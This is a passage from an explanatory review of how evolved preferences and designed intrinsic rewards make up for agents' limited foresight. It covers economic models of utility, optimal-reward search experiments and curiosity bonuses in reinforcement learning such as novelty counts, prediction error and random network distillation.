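A fixed liking has to work in situations where the quality of the agent's information varies. A hunter may know roughly how dangerous today's hunt would be but have little idea whether it is safe to skip a meal, since a famine can follow many good years. A strong liking for meat would send the hunter out on days when it is better to stay home, while a weak liking would lead the hunter to pass up meat that is already at hand.

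Samuelson and Swinkels's solution is choice-set dependence, in which the utility of a choice depends on what else is available. In one of their examples, an option should get a push of 3/8 when it is present to the senses, but only 1/8 when it is at a distance. A liking of 1/8 for the option and a penalty of 1/4 for turning it down when it is present produce both pushes. The push is usually stronger where the agent's information is less useful, though Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case where the pattern reverses.

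The penalty creates self-control problems. People who are content to leave cashews in the pantry find it hard to resist a bowl of them on the table, and may be happiest if somebody takes the bowl away. In this model, such a conflict is a by-product of preferences that improved choices overall, and it would have arisen even in the environment where those preferences evolved.

### Objections to the models

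All of these models treat evolution as if it chose the best available utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels can defend this within their model, because an individual's success does not depend on what others do, and fitness rises steadily as y approaches its best value, so small mutations are enough to reach it. Rayo and Robson do not model the evolutionary process. Neither paper shows that selection on real animals was strong or steady enough to shape a preference this precisely.

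The philosopher Jack Vromen criticised Robson's earlier papers in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* (2003). He doubts that our ancestors faced anything like a two-armed bandit, and notes that Robson offers no evidence that they did. This objection seems the weaker part of his case, since an animal choosing between two feeding grounds has roughly that problem.

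Vromen's criticism of the rule of thumb is more damaging. An individual following Robson's rule tries both arms in turn, keeps a running total of the difference in their payoffs, and commits to one arm when the difference is large enough. This could take a good memory. Vromen imagines a simpler creature that repeats an act if the last result was satisfying enough and otherwise switches. Even with the right utility function, such a creature might switch back and forth indefinitely. Vromen concludes that Robson has explained why it is useful to be clever once one has preferences, but has taken the preferences for granted.

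Vromen also objects to the rival Robson chose for comparison, an automaton whose genes dictate each choice. There is no evidence that our ancestors competed with such creatures, and genes can also shape what an animal learns easily. Rayo and Robson's later paper discusses such a case. Monkeys are not born afraid of snakes, but they readily learn to fear them by watching another monkey react to one, and they are much harder to teach to fear flowers this way.

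The objection that the agent would have to be clever is weaker against Samuelson and Swinkels, who assume an agent that processes information poorly. But they too start with an agent that wants reproductive success and ask what should be added. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, suggest that feelings guided behaviour before animals could predict, though they admit this is speculative. If so, no ancestor cared only about offspring, and the puzzle is why feelings kept guiding behaviour once animals could predict. One answer, which Samuelson and Swinkels's result still supports, is that prediction never became good enough to replace them.

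Korb and Brumley accept that utility makes up for gaps in agents' predictions, but accuse Samuelson and Swinkels of inferring that utility has no connection with fitness. This accusation seems inconsistent with Samuelson and Swinkels's statement that an act with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. To test the supposed inference, Korb and Brumley simulated a population of agents that chose between two acts and passed on their utilities with small mutations. The correlation between utility and fitness was about −0.012 when agents overestimated one of the acts, about +0.012 when they underestimated it, and close to zero when they were accurate.

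These correlations are tiny. Korb and Brumley also kept both acts' chances of success fixed throughout each run. When one act is always better, a liking for it can be far too strong without doing any harm. Samuelson and Swinkels had already pointed out that the problem is trivial in that case, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether selection would tune a liking to close decisions.

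### From food to exploring and play

Samuelson and Swinkels write mostly about food, sex and danger, and do not discuss curiosity or play. But the exploration bonus in the box game does the same job as y, because it makes the one-step planner buy a first clue that it undervalues. The planner errs because it looks only one step ahead, whereas their agent misreads its signals. Their proof still applies, because it depends on how estimates relate to the truth, not on why they are wrong.

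Selection could therefore favour a drive to explore if short-sighted animals regularly undervalue exploring when their options are close in value. The drive would only need to account for the benefits that an animal fails to foresee. A rat that searches a corridor because it expects food there doesn't need curiosity to do so, just as courtship doesn't need a utility of its own.

The argument from small samples may be stronger for exploring than for food. Hunger fades soon after a meal, so an animal can learn within days that eating is worthwhile. Knowing an escape route may be useful only once in a lifetime, when a predator comes, and an animal that has not explored beforehand may not survive to learn this. Selection works across many lives, so it can favour exploring even though each animal sees little of the benefit.

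The requirement of a stable environment is harder to meet. Fat has always supplied energy, but the value of exploring depends on the number of predators and how quickly food supplies move. Even so, the general usefulness of knowing one's surroundings may have been stable. If ancestral experience is a less precise guide to exploring than to eating, Rayo and Robson's model implies that the inherited drive to explore should be weaker and local conditions should have more influence on whether an animal explores.

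Animals also need to fear some unknown things. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite with a mushroom that kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous, but most people who try it learn from the illness and stop. Someone who crosses the swamp safely learns nothing and keeps crossing until a snake bites. So fear is most useful for dangers that give no warning, and an animal can more safely be curious about things that usually hurt it without killing it.

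A constant utility y also can't explain why interest in a place wears off, as it did in Berlyne's rats, because the agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model chooses only once. The utility would have to fall as the place became familiar. Choice-set dependence suggests that novelty could trigger the utility. A penalty for leaving a new object unexamined would also resemble Berlyne's account of curiosity as a discomfort that information relieves.

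These models apply less directly to play than to exploration. A young animal that chases its sibling gets no food and often learns nothing specific about its surroundings, and any benefit may come months later. If play increased fitness in ways the animal could not foresee, the models would explain why animals enjoy it. But the models assume this increase, so enjoyment does not prove that it exists, and only measurements of survival and breeding can settle the question. Animals might also enjoy play as a side effect of some other drive. The models leave out this possibility because they solve only for the utility function that best serves fitness.

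## Rewards that improve agents with limited planning depth

Researchers use algebra in the evolutionary models to work out which likings would serve an animal best. With a simulated agent, they can find out by trial, giving the agent a known limit, such as a short planning depth, and testing many internal rewards on it.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues proposed this search as a way to study where motives come from. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restated it for a designer who is building a single agent:

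R* = arg max E[U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩], over all R in 𝓡

Here 𝓡 is the set of internal rewards the designer will consider, and G(R) is the agent pursuing the internal reward R. This agent acts in the environment M, which produces a history h of observations and actions. U(h) is the objective reward the agent accumulates over that history, and E averages it over the possible histories. The solution, R*, is the internal reward that gives the highest average objective reward.

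In the rat's maze, a bonus of 0.5 per new corridor would be smaller than the effort of a step, so the rat would stay at the start. The designer would therefore choose the bonus of 2, which gets the rat to the food.

If the candidates include the objective reward, the best candidate does at least as well as the objective reward on average, because the designer can always choose the objective reward. The formula doesn't give the size of any improvement, which depends on the agent. For example, the same bonus would not help a rat that could think eight junctions ahead.

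### Playing with empty boxes

Singh and colleagues tried the search in a small grid world with two boxes. Walls divide the 36 squares into four rooms, and the boxes are in two of the grid's four corners. They stay there for the agent's whole life, but the corners vary between lives. A closed box normally contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat then or the food escapes. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step.

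This agent uses Q-learning and doesn't plan at all. It keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and adjusts the estimates as rewards arrive. With enough time in an unchanging world, it would need only a reward for eating. But it lives for only 10,000 steps in one version of the experiment and 20,000 in the other, and in the longer life there is no food for the first 10,000 steps.

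Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 internal rewards. Each gave a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. None could depend on the agent's location, so the reward could not encode where the boxes were, and the agent had to learn this itself.

In the shorter life, the best reward function rewarded the agent for eating and, by a smaller amount, for being hungry with a box half-open. In the longer life, a hungry agent got −0.05 on most steps and −0.01 when one box was half-open. This smaller penalty was enough to make the agent spend the first half of its life running between empty boxes and opening them, so when food appeared, it had already learned how to get it.

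With the best reward that depended only on eating, the agent collected less food and mostly waited beside one box for it to close. The comparison was fair because that reward also included a small penalty for each hungry step. This penalty makes untried actions look better than familiar ones, so the agent explores efficiently at first. Without it, a reward for eating did much worse. Some other candidate rewards made the agent keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward overall did, but then the agent didn't take the time to eat.

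The search could find a reward that favored opening boxes only because Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes. But they did not build in that preference, and the search could have given half-open boxes no special value.

When an agent's life is short, the best internal reward may also make it dislike the more profitable skill. In another of Sorg's simulated worlds, eating a worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and eating a fish is worth 1. To get a fish, the agent must carry a worm to the pond without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lives between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward made worms attractive and punished the agent for eating fish, because it would not live long enough to profit from learning to fish. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, these preferences reversed. An agent that kept the designer's ranking of fish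 above worms did better to eat worms if its life was shorter than about 40,000 steps.

### Planning depth in the corridors

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the search to agents that do plan. Their first agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it a new worm appears at the end of one of the others. The bird always sees where the worm is. It learns from experience where its actions lead, and values an action a in state s by looking d steps ahead:

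Q_d(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + 0.99 · max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

T is the bird's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to state s′, and R is the internal reward for getting there. The bird then adds the value of the best next action a′, slightly discounted and calculated with one fewer step. When no steps remain, it stops and counts all later rewards as zero.

A bird may need to look eight steps ahead to find a worm in its plans. With less foresight and a reward only for eating, it often finds that every action is worth 0, and then it chooses at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore considered internal rewards of the form

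R = β_E · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The second part is 0 for an action it took one step ago and 0.9 for one it took ten steps ago. If β_c is positive, the bird likes doing what it hasn't done lately.

They searched for the best two weights for each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested the resulting birds for 200,000 steps. The liking for neglected actions helped most at middling depths. In some cases, a bird with the best internal reward matched or outperformed one that pursued only worms and looked two steps further ahead. The reward made no difference at depth 0, because a bird at that depth ignores rewards and moves at random. From depth 8 onwards, rewarding only eating was enough to produce the best possible behaviour.

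The bird often goes down a corridor that has no worm in it. This wastes some steps, but random movement wastes more, because a random walker keeps retracing its path. The bonus makes the bird search the grid systematically until a worm comes within its planning depth. After that, the reward for eating can guide it, as it did for the rat.

### Food the agent cannot see

In the second experiment, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but can see the worm only when standing on the same square. It also doesn't remember which corridor ends it has checked since its last meal. The table shows each agent's score per step and its total over the 200,000 test steps.

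| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does far worse than one that moves at random. It has found worms in certain places before, so it predicts that it may find them there again. It forgets that it has just looked, so it keeps returning to the same place. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because every plan uses the same false prediction. The best internal reward gives neglected actions a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147. The bonus for neglected actions has to be large enough to pull the bird away from a place where it wrongly expects food.

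The unbounded agent tracks where the worm could still be and uses this to plan. The best internal reward gets the bird about two-thirds of the way to that agent's score without improving the bird's memory or predictions.

The bird must keep exploring for its whole life, which sets this bonus apart from shaping rewards, a common way to speed up learning. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that researchers in the 1990s trained to ride to a goal, with a small bonus for heading the right way. It rode in circles unless they also punished it for heading the wrong way. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which added rewards avoid this problem by leaving the best policy unchanged. Adding one of these has the same effect as giving the agent better initial estimates of value, which it gradually replaces with its own. Such a reward would not help the forgetful bird, because the policy it thinks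 best for finding worms keeps it stuck.

### Avoiding what the agent cannot model

In the third experiment, the drive that helped was partly an aversion. The middle of the grid contains a dark room two squares long, and the bird cannot tell which of the two squares it is on. The worm is always in one of two corners on the far side of the grid, so the shortest route to a new worm may go through the room. The bird's model assumes that its next position depends only on what it can currently observe, which is false inside the room. When rewarded only for eating, the bird repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side because it expects to sometimes come out on the other.

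Sorg and colleagues let the internal reward depend on eating, on how rarely the bird had taken an action, and on how wrong its recent predictions had been in that situation. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for rarely tried actions and −0.963 for prediction error. With these weights, the bird learned to take the long way round and scored 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 for a bird rewarded only for eating and 0.0903 for the best agent that avoids the room. An unbounded agent would probably walk through the room and do a little better.

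The reward includes a small bonus for rarely tried actions because every part of the model predicts badly at first. Without it, a bird that disliked bad predictions might avoid places it could have learned to predict. The bonus fades as the bird gains experience, but the bird keeps making mistakes in the dark room, so it keeps avoiding that room. Many hand-designed curiosity rewards instead increase with prediction error, which in this world would draw an agent into the dark room.

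A fourth experiment replaced the dark room with a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model cannot represent this, because it treats the bird's movement as independent of where the worm is. The best weights were almost the same as before. The weights chosen for the dark room scored 0.0782, compared with 0.0806 for weights chosen for the fan and 0.0335 for a reward only for eating. So the aversion carried over to a second kind of modelling mistake. However, both worlds are tiny, and in both the bird could reach food by a route it understood. If the only route to food went through the dark room, the same aversion might keep the bird from eating.

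### The conjecture about unbounded agents

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from an internal reward that differs from the objective one, and that such rewards can help less as an agent's limits loosen. They define the unbounded agent as the best possible rule for turning histories into actions, so the first part of the conjecture is close to a truism, because no change of reward can improve an agent that already behaves in the best possible way. Sorg's thesis presents this part as following from the definitions.

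The second part is a stronger claim with less evidence behind it. The corridor experiment varied the planning depth step by step, and the benefit rose before it fell. With the hidden food and in the dark room, the bird planned without any fixed limit but still benefited enormously from an internal reward, because its model was wrong. A far-sighted agent is therefore not necessarily "unbounded" in this sense, and neither is a very capable machine that reasons from a false model.

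The conjecture is also only that the benefit of a drive disappears in an unbounded agent, not that such an agent would be worse off with a drive or would get rid of it.

### Where the foresight came from

With the right bonus reward, a short-sighted bird behaves as though it had looked further ahead. The information needed to choose that bonus came from a search in which the experimenters ran simulated agents in their environments and kept the rewards that worked well. Testing each of the 54,000 candidates in the boxes world for just one 20,000-step life would take more than a billion steps. The agent playing with empty boxes could not predict that food would arrive halfway through its life, but the search used results from whole lives in which it did. Natural selection similarly draws on the outcomes of many whole lives, more than an animal that raises only a few young could observe.

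The people who choose the candidate rewards can also supply foresight. Sorg and colleagues' fifth experiment used a standard test problem, a two-jointed arm that must swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the arm for the height of its tip helped it learn at every setting of its learning method except the coarsest. But whoever proposed that reward already knew that the arm had to raise its tip to succeed.

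In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) asked whether searching for a helpful internal reward is still worthwhile when the search uses the agent's own computing time. They call it weak mitigation when such a reward exists, regardless of how much computation it takes to find. Strong mitigation means that an agent with a fixed amount of computing time does better by using part of it to learn an internal reward than by using all of it to plan for the objective reward.

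In a slightly larger corridor world, learning an internal reward strongly mitigated the effects of limited planning depth, but only when time was short. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, a shallow planner that learned its internal reward did better than a deeper planner that did not. With more time, the deeper planner did better, and at a depth of 11 it behaved optimally. Some of the shallow planner's foresight was built in, because its reward could depend on the distance to the food, which points an agent in roughly the right direction.

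No single internal reward helped a simulated taxi much. A taxi that learned to change its reward based on its own location and its passenger's did better than a plain planner when decisions had to take less than about 4 milliseconds. It did poorly when it also had to learn how its world worked.

The largest test was the board game Othello. The internal reward gave a weight to the pieces on each square, and learning the weights could nearly double the time per decision at the same planning settings. Given equal time, the agent that learned its reward still scored better against a fixed opponent. However, it had up to 30,000 games to learn from, and the plain planner made no use of such experience. Sorg's thesis partly answers this objection by comparing learned rewards with another use of experience, learning how good the positions at the end of the lookahead are. The learned rewards did better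 in tests that included Othello.

If other agents can use the reward that a search finds, the search can be worth the effort even when one agent's lifetime gains would not justify it. Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation may be worthwhile when the agent uses the discovered reward for long enough. Inherited drives are an extreme case, because they were selected over earlier generations and the animals that have them do none of the searching.

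### Learning the reward within a lifetime

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, introduced the method that Bratman and colleagues used in Othello. Sorg and colleagues believed it was the first method to improve an internal reward during an agent's lifetime. A small change in the internal reward slightly changes how likely the planner is to choose each action. The method calculates these changes in probability, estimates from experience whether they raise the objective reward, and adjusts the internal reward accordingly.

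In a version of the corridor world where six steps of foresight were enough, agents with less foresight improved as they learned their rewards, while those with six steps gained nothing. Even agents at depth 0 improved, because here they compare the immediate rewards of their actions. In the earlier experiment, agents at depth 0 ignored rewards, so their lack of improvement was a result of that experiment's definition of depth.

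How much foresight can a reward carry? In principle it can carry all of it. Suppose a designer wants an agent to give each action a, after each observation o, the score C(o, a). If the reward can take a separate value for every such pair, the designer can set

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ · Σ T(o′ | o, a) · max C(o′, a′)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. An agent that plans without a depth limit adds the expected value of what comes next, which is exactly the amount the formula subtracts, and so arrives at C(o, a). This works even if its model T is badly wrong. But the reward then amounts to a list of what to do in every situation, and the agent's planning contributes nothing.

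Such a list can take a long time to learn. Sorg and colleagues gave some agents a false model that left out the walls between the corridors. The agents eventually behaved optimally at every planning depth, but they took more than ten times as long to learn as with a correct model. Of these agents, the one that didn't use the model at all learned fastest.

A general reward for visiting places and taking actions the agent has neglected needs only a few weights. With a correct model and a planning depth of three to five, agents with this reward reached the best score sooner than agents that learned a separate reward for every situation. With a planning depth below three, agents with the general reward never reached that score.

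### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Later researchers made the outer search more efficient and ran it over more agent lifetimes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reviews work in which an outer process learned internal rewards over many lifetimes. These rewards also helped other kinds of agents and still worked when the environment's rules changed. A reward that helps different kinds of agents probably reflects something about the environments as well as the limits of the agent it was trained with. Another group used a population of agents in many environments to discover a whole learning rule, which did better than existing rules on Atari games.

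Researchers mentioned in the same review evolved reward functions by genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs. They expected reward search to help most when environments vary, when environments change over time, and when agents' lives are short. The boxes world has all three features.

Learned rewards don't come with the guarantee that Ng, Harada and Russell proved for shaping rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the gradient method with methods by Zheng and colleagues (2018) and Hu and colleagues (2020). In the Hu method, an outer process learns how much weight to give an added reward, and no theorem ensures that the agent's best policy stays the same. This may not be a problem for a bounded agent, since the forgetful bird needed a different policy. But the designer has to test whether the new behaviour is better.

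*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually give an exploration bonus a fixed, hand-tuned weight, although the best weight may vary between tasks, stages of training and even states. It proposes adjusting the weight automatically. In the corridor experiments, the best weight depended on how far ahead the agent could plan, which is one reason to expect the best weight to vary.

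In robotics, language models now propose candidate reward functions. *EvoNav* (2026) starts with a simple reward for a robot moving through a crowd, made up of a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for the distance to the goal. A language model rewrites this reward as many short programs and revises them based on how robots trained with them perform. *InterEvolve* (2026) designs rewards for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. A language model chooses the terms and stages of the reward, and a numerical optimiser tunes the constants.

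These systems search for rewards that make a particular task easier to learn, and a drive to explore is only one possible result. The search draws on a language model trained on a great deal of text about what tends to work. *InterEvolve* stores each finished reward program in a library and can adapt it for later tasks, so one search can help with several tasks.

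## Curiosity and novelty rewards in machine learning

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues let a search choose the internal reward. Most researchers in machine learning instead write an exploration bonus by hand and add it to the reward for the task:

r = e + β · i

Here e is the task reward, i is the bonus, and β is the bonus's weight. The formulas for i reward exploring different things, and each can lead an agent to pursue something useless.

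### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks as a place becomes familiar. If the agent has been in a state n times, the bonus might be

i = 1/n or i = 1/√n

A rat entering a corridor for the fourth time would receive a novelty reward of 0.25 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. Under both formulas, its interest declines with repeated visits, as it did in Berlyne's rats.

In 2009 Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng showed that an agent with a bonus of this kind can come close to the ideal planner, which reasons over its own future beliefs but is usually impractical to compute. Their agent plans as if its average estimate of the world were correct, and adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward for an action it has already tried n times in that state. They proved that, if β is large enough, the agent does noticeably worse than the ideal planner on only a limited number of steps. The proof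 applies to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead in a world with few enough states to list.

Kolter and Ng also proved that a bonus that fades this quickly can leave an agent stuck with a suboptimal policy. The ideal planner can get stuck too, because it stops testing an option once it expects another test to lose more reward than it gains. A bonus of 1/√n fades slowly enough to avoid this, but makes the agent explore more than the ideal planner would.

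Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world through a camera or a game screen, because it hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice. Pseudo-counts are one way round this. A statistical model gives the current picture a probability ρ, then trains on that picture once and gives it a new probability ρ′. In the formula that Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, set out, the pseudo-count is

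n ≈ 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1)

If the model's probability for a picture rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the picture counts as if the agent had seen it five times, and a bonus of 1/√n, where n is this count, is about 0.45. The count depends on which pictures the model treats as alike, so a change of wallpaper could make a familiar room count as new.

### Rewarding surprise

Another kind of bonus rewards the agent for events that it predicted badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the formula

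i = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The agent sees x, takes action a and then sees x′. The function φ reduces a picture to a short list of features, and f is the agent's prediction of the features of x′. The bonus is the squared error of this prediction. Suppose the agent predicts that a lever will leave a door at position 0, but the door moves to 3. The bonus is 9. Once the agent has learned to predict 2.9, the bonus is only 0.01.

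How well curiosity works depends a good deal on which features the agent predicts. Agents that tried to predict every pixel did badly in all the environments Burda and colleagues tested, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced a better method, in which the agent learns features by working out which action led from one picture to the next. These features mostly describe things the agent can affect. In one experiment in that paper, agents practised on one map of the game Doom with curiosity as their only reward. They then learned to reach a goal on a new map faster than agents trained from scratch with both curiosity and a reward for reaching the goal.

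The large study covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents trained without the games' points, which the experimenters used only to evaluate them. The experimenters also hid the signal that a game had ended, because an agent that loses all further reward at death may learn to survive for that reason alone. Curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used features learned from actions, and in 70 per cent when they used features from an untrained neural network. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training normally tunes.) An agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels.

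Outscoring random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, some curious agents failed it. An agent that gets no reward for points can still score them by seeking what it can't predict. In Breakout, each brick that the ball knocks out makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at putting rewards where a curious player will go. If so, the results are weaker evidence about worlds that nobody designed to be interesting.

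A bonus for surprise can also produce something that looks like play. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a simulated room with one or two simple objects and no task. One network learned to predict the effects of the agent's actions, and a second learned to predict the first one's errors. The agent favoured actions for which the second network predicted large errors. It first learned how its own movements changed its view. Once it could predict those changes, it turned to the objects, and eventually interacted with them in about 60 per cent of frames.

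With two objects in the room, some agents went on to gather both and play with them together. This happened when the second network forecast errors 40 steps ahead, but not when it forecast only 5. Agents driven by surprise therefore still needed foresight, because the most surprising situations took several steps to set up. Play improved the agents' predictions of how objects move, and the visual features they learned helped with recognising and locating objects.

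### The noisy television

If one corridor of the rat's maze contains a television showing static, the agent's prediction errors about the corridors might fall from 4 to 3 to 2 as it learns, while its error about the static stays at 9. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will watch the static indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward only for reaching it. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

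A second 2018 paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues), lists four possible causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the world, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and a failure of the learning process. Prediction error is a good guide to exploring only when it comes from too little experience. The errors in Sorg's dark room came from a model that was too simple.

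### Copying a random network

Random network distillation, the method that this second paper introduced, avoids trouble from randomness and from overly simple models by giving the agent something else to predict. The designer takes a neural network, sets its numbers at random and never trains it. This network, f, turns each picture x into an arbitrary list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to copy it, and the bonus is the copying error:

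i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

If f turns a familiar room into (0.3, −1.2) and the copy gives (0.3, −1.0), the bonus is 0.04. For a new room, f might give (2.0, 0.5) and the copy (0.5, 0.5), for a bonus of 2.25. f's outputs are arbitrary, but they never change for a given picture, so the copy can in principle learn them.

The bonus therefore measures how unfamiliar a picture is, much as a count does. This suggests that the bonus for watching a television with ten channels should soon fade, while static that never repeats could keep earning some. Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a case similar to the static in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They gave agents driving a simulated car an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. Agents with the random-network bonus covered 45.5 per cent of the possible positions and speeds without that action, but only 28 per cent with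 it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, the standard test of exploration was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and opens doors while dodging deadly obstacles. Rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Burda and colleagues trained agents on this and five other hard games, for nearly two billion frames in most runs. These are the average scores they reported in 2018.

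| Game | Random-network bonus | Surprise bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

The surprise bonus did so badly in Montezuma's Revenge because the game unintentionally recreated the noisy television problem. It sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, a standard precaution against agents that memorise a sequence of moves. An agent near a doorway could therefore never predict whether one more step would take it through, so it kept earning the bonus by going back and forth between two rooms.

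The best agent with a random-network bonus often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but seldom finished the level. The level has six doors and four keys, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To finish, the player must leave two easy doors locked and save two keys for the last two doors. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, which outweighed the bonus for saving a key. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus can handle the consequences of short-term decisions but not decisions that need coordinating over a long time, so it made up for only some of the agent's missing foresight.

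Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates, a habit its designers called "dancing with skulls". Such situations are hard to reach and survive, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and the bonus for them stays high.

Ali Taïga and colleagues doubted how much of this progress was due to the bonuses. Earlier papers had used different learning programs and amounts of training, so Ali Taïga's group tested every bonus with the same program and 200 million frames of training. They tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, where an old pseudo-count method scored about 5,000 points, matching the newer ones. On five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than a program that simply took a random action now and then.

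In games that are easy to explore, bonuses usually gave no benefit or did harm. The pseudo-count agent did worse in four of the five games in that test, and agents with the surprise and random-network bonuses only matched random exploration. Random actions already find points in such games, so a bonus has little to add, and it makes the agent maximise something other than its score. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reported a similar pattern for an earlier surprise bonus. Agents with that bonus learned faster than random explorers on a set of 14 games but scored lower in Q\*bert.

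Ali Taïga and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long as Burda and colleagues and left out some of their other techniques, so the bonus may still account for much of the 8,152 points. Later programs have passed these scores. In 2020 the program Agent57 beat the average human score on all 57 standard Atari games. It still used novelty bonuses, but a bandit method set how strongly to weight them and how far into the future to count rewards.

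### Rewarding what the agent learns

Static is surprising, but an agent learns nothing from watching it. Information gain measures learning directly, by how far an observation D changes the agent's beliefs about which world w it is in:

IG = Σ p(w | D) · log₂ [p(w | D) / p(w)]

Each clue in the box game doubles the probability of every box that remains, so it gives 1 bit. Another screen of static gives 0 bits to an agent that already knows the static is random, so in theory the television doesn't attract it. But a bit about the wallpaper counts as much as a bit about the prize. An agent that sees through a camera also cannot keep a probability for every possible world, so it has to approximate.

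Learning progress is a cheaper stand-in. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 1991, and Oudeyer and others developed it with robots. The bonus is the fall in prediction error:

i = error before learning − error after learning

An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction error gets a reward of 1 when its error about a corridor falls from 4 to 3, but nothing for watching static if its error stays at 9. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine a learner with four possible activities. It ignores one that is so easy there is nothing left to learn and another that is impossible to predict. It works on whichever of the other two it is improving at faster, then moves to the remaining one when its progress levels off.

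They also describe a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat, with a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit, and a second robot that copied its sounds. Rewarded only for learning progress, the robot began with random movements, then tried many kinds of actions on the objects, and settled on the actions that suited each one. Nobody had programmed this order, and it sometimes differed between runs. The robot did not have to plan, because it sought only immediate progress and the setting returned to a rest position after each attempt.

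This kind of learner can give up on a skill too early. If the first hours of practice bring no improvement, the skill earns no more reward than static does, however much the learner could achieve later. The one-step planner rejects the first clue in the box game for much the same reason. Progress is also hard to measure, because the agent has to compare its current predictions with those it would have made earlier, using noisy observations.

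Hou and colleagues address the measurement problem by training a second network to predict what the model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the log of that predicted error minus the log of the model's current error. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero when the agent has learned nothing. They describe this result as proof that more information always brings a larger bonus, which is a stronger claim.

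In the simplest test, one picture was always followed by an identical one and another by a random one. The learning-progress bonus fell to about zero for both after about 150 steps. A bonus that subtracts estimated noise took about 400 steps to do the same, and was higher for the random pictures until then. A bonus for pictures unlike those in memory stayed higher for the random pictures throughout.

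In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the learning-progress agent reached 1,434 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when random photographs appeared whenever it stood idle, the most of any method in both conditions. Without noise, the bonus for being unlike remembered states did best, with 1,276. With the simulated car and no noise, four other methods explored more than learning progress, which covered 76.5 per cent compared with 91 for the best. With noise, learning progress led with 67 per cent to 61, though its results varied a lot over only five runs. An agent that seeks learning progress therefore seems to give up some exploration when there is no noise in exchange for being less affected by noise when there is. On Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues report that the learning-progress agent scored meaningfully within 20 million steps, while the random-network bonus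 needed 50 million.

### Rewarding control

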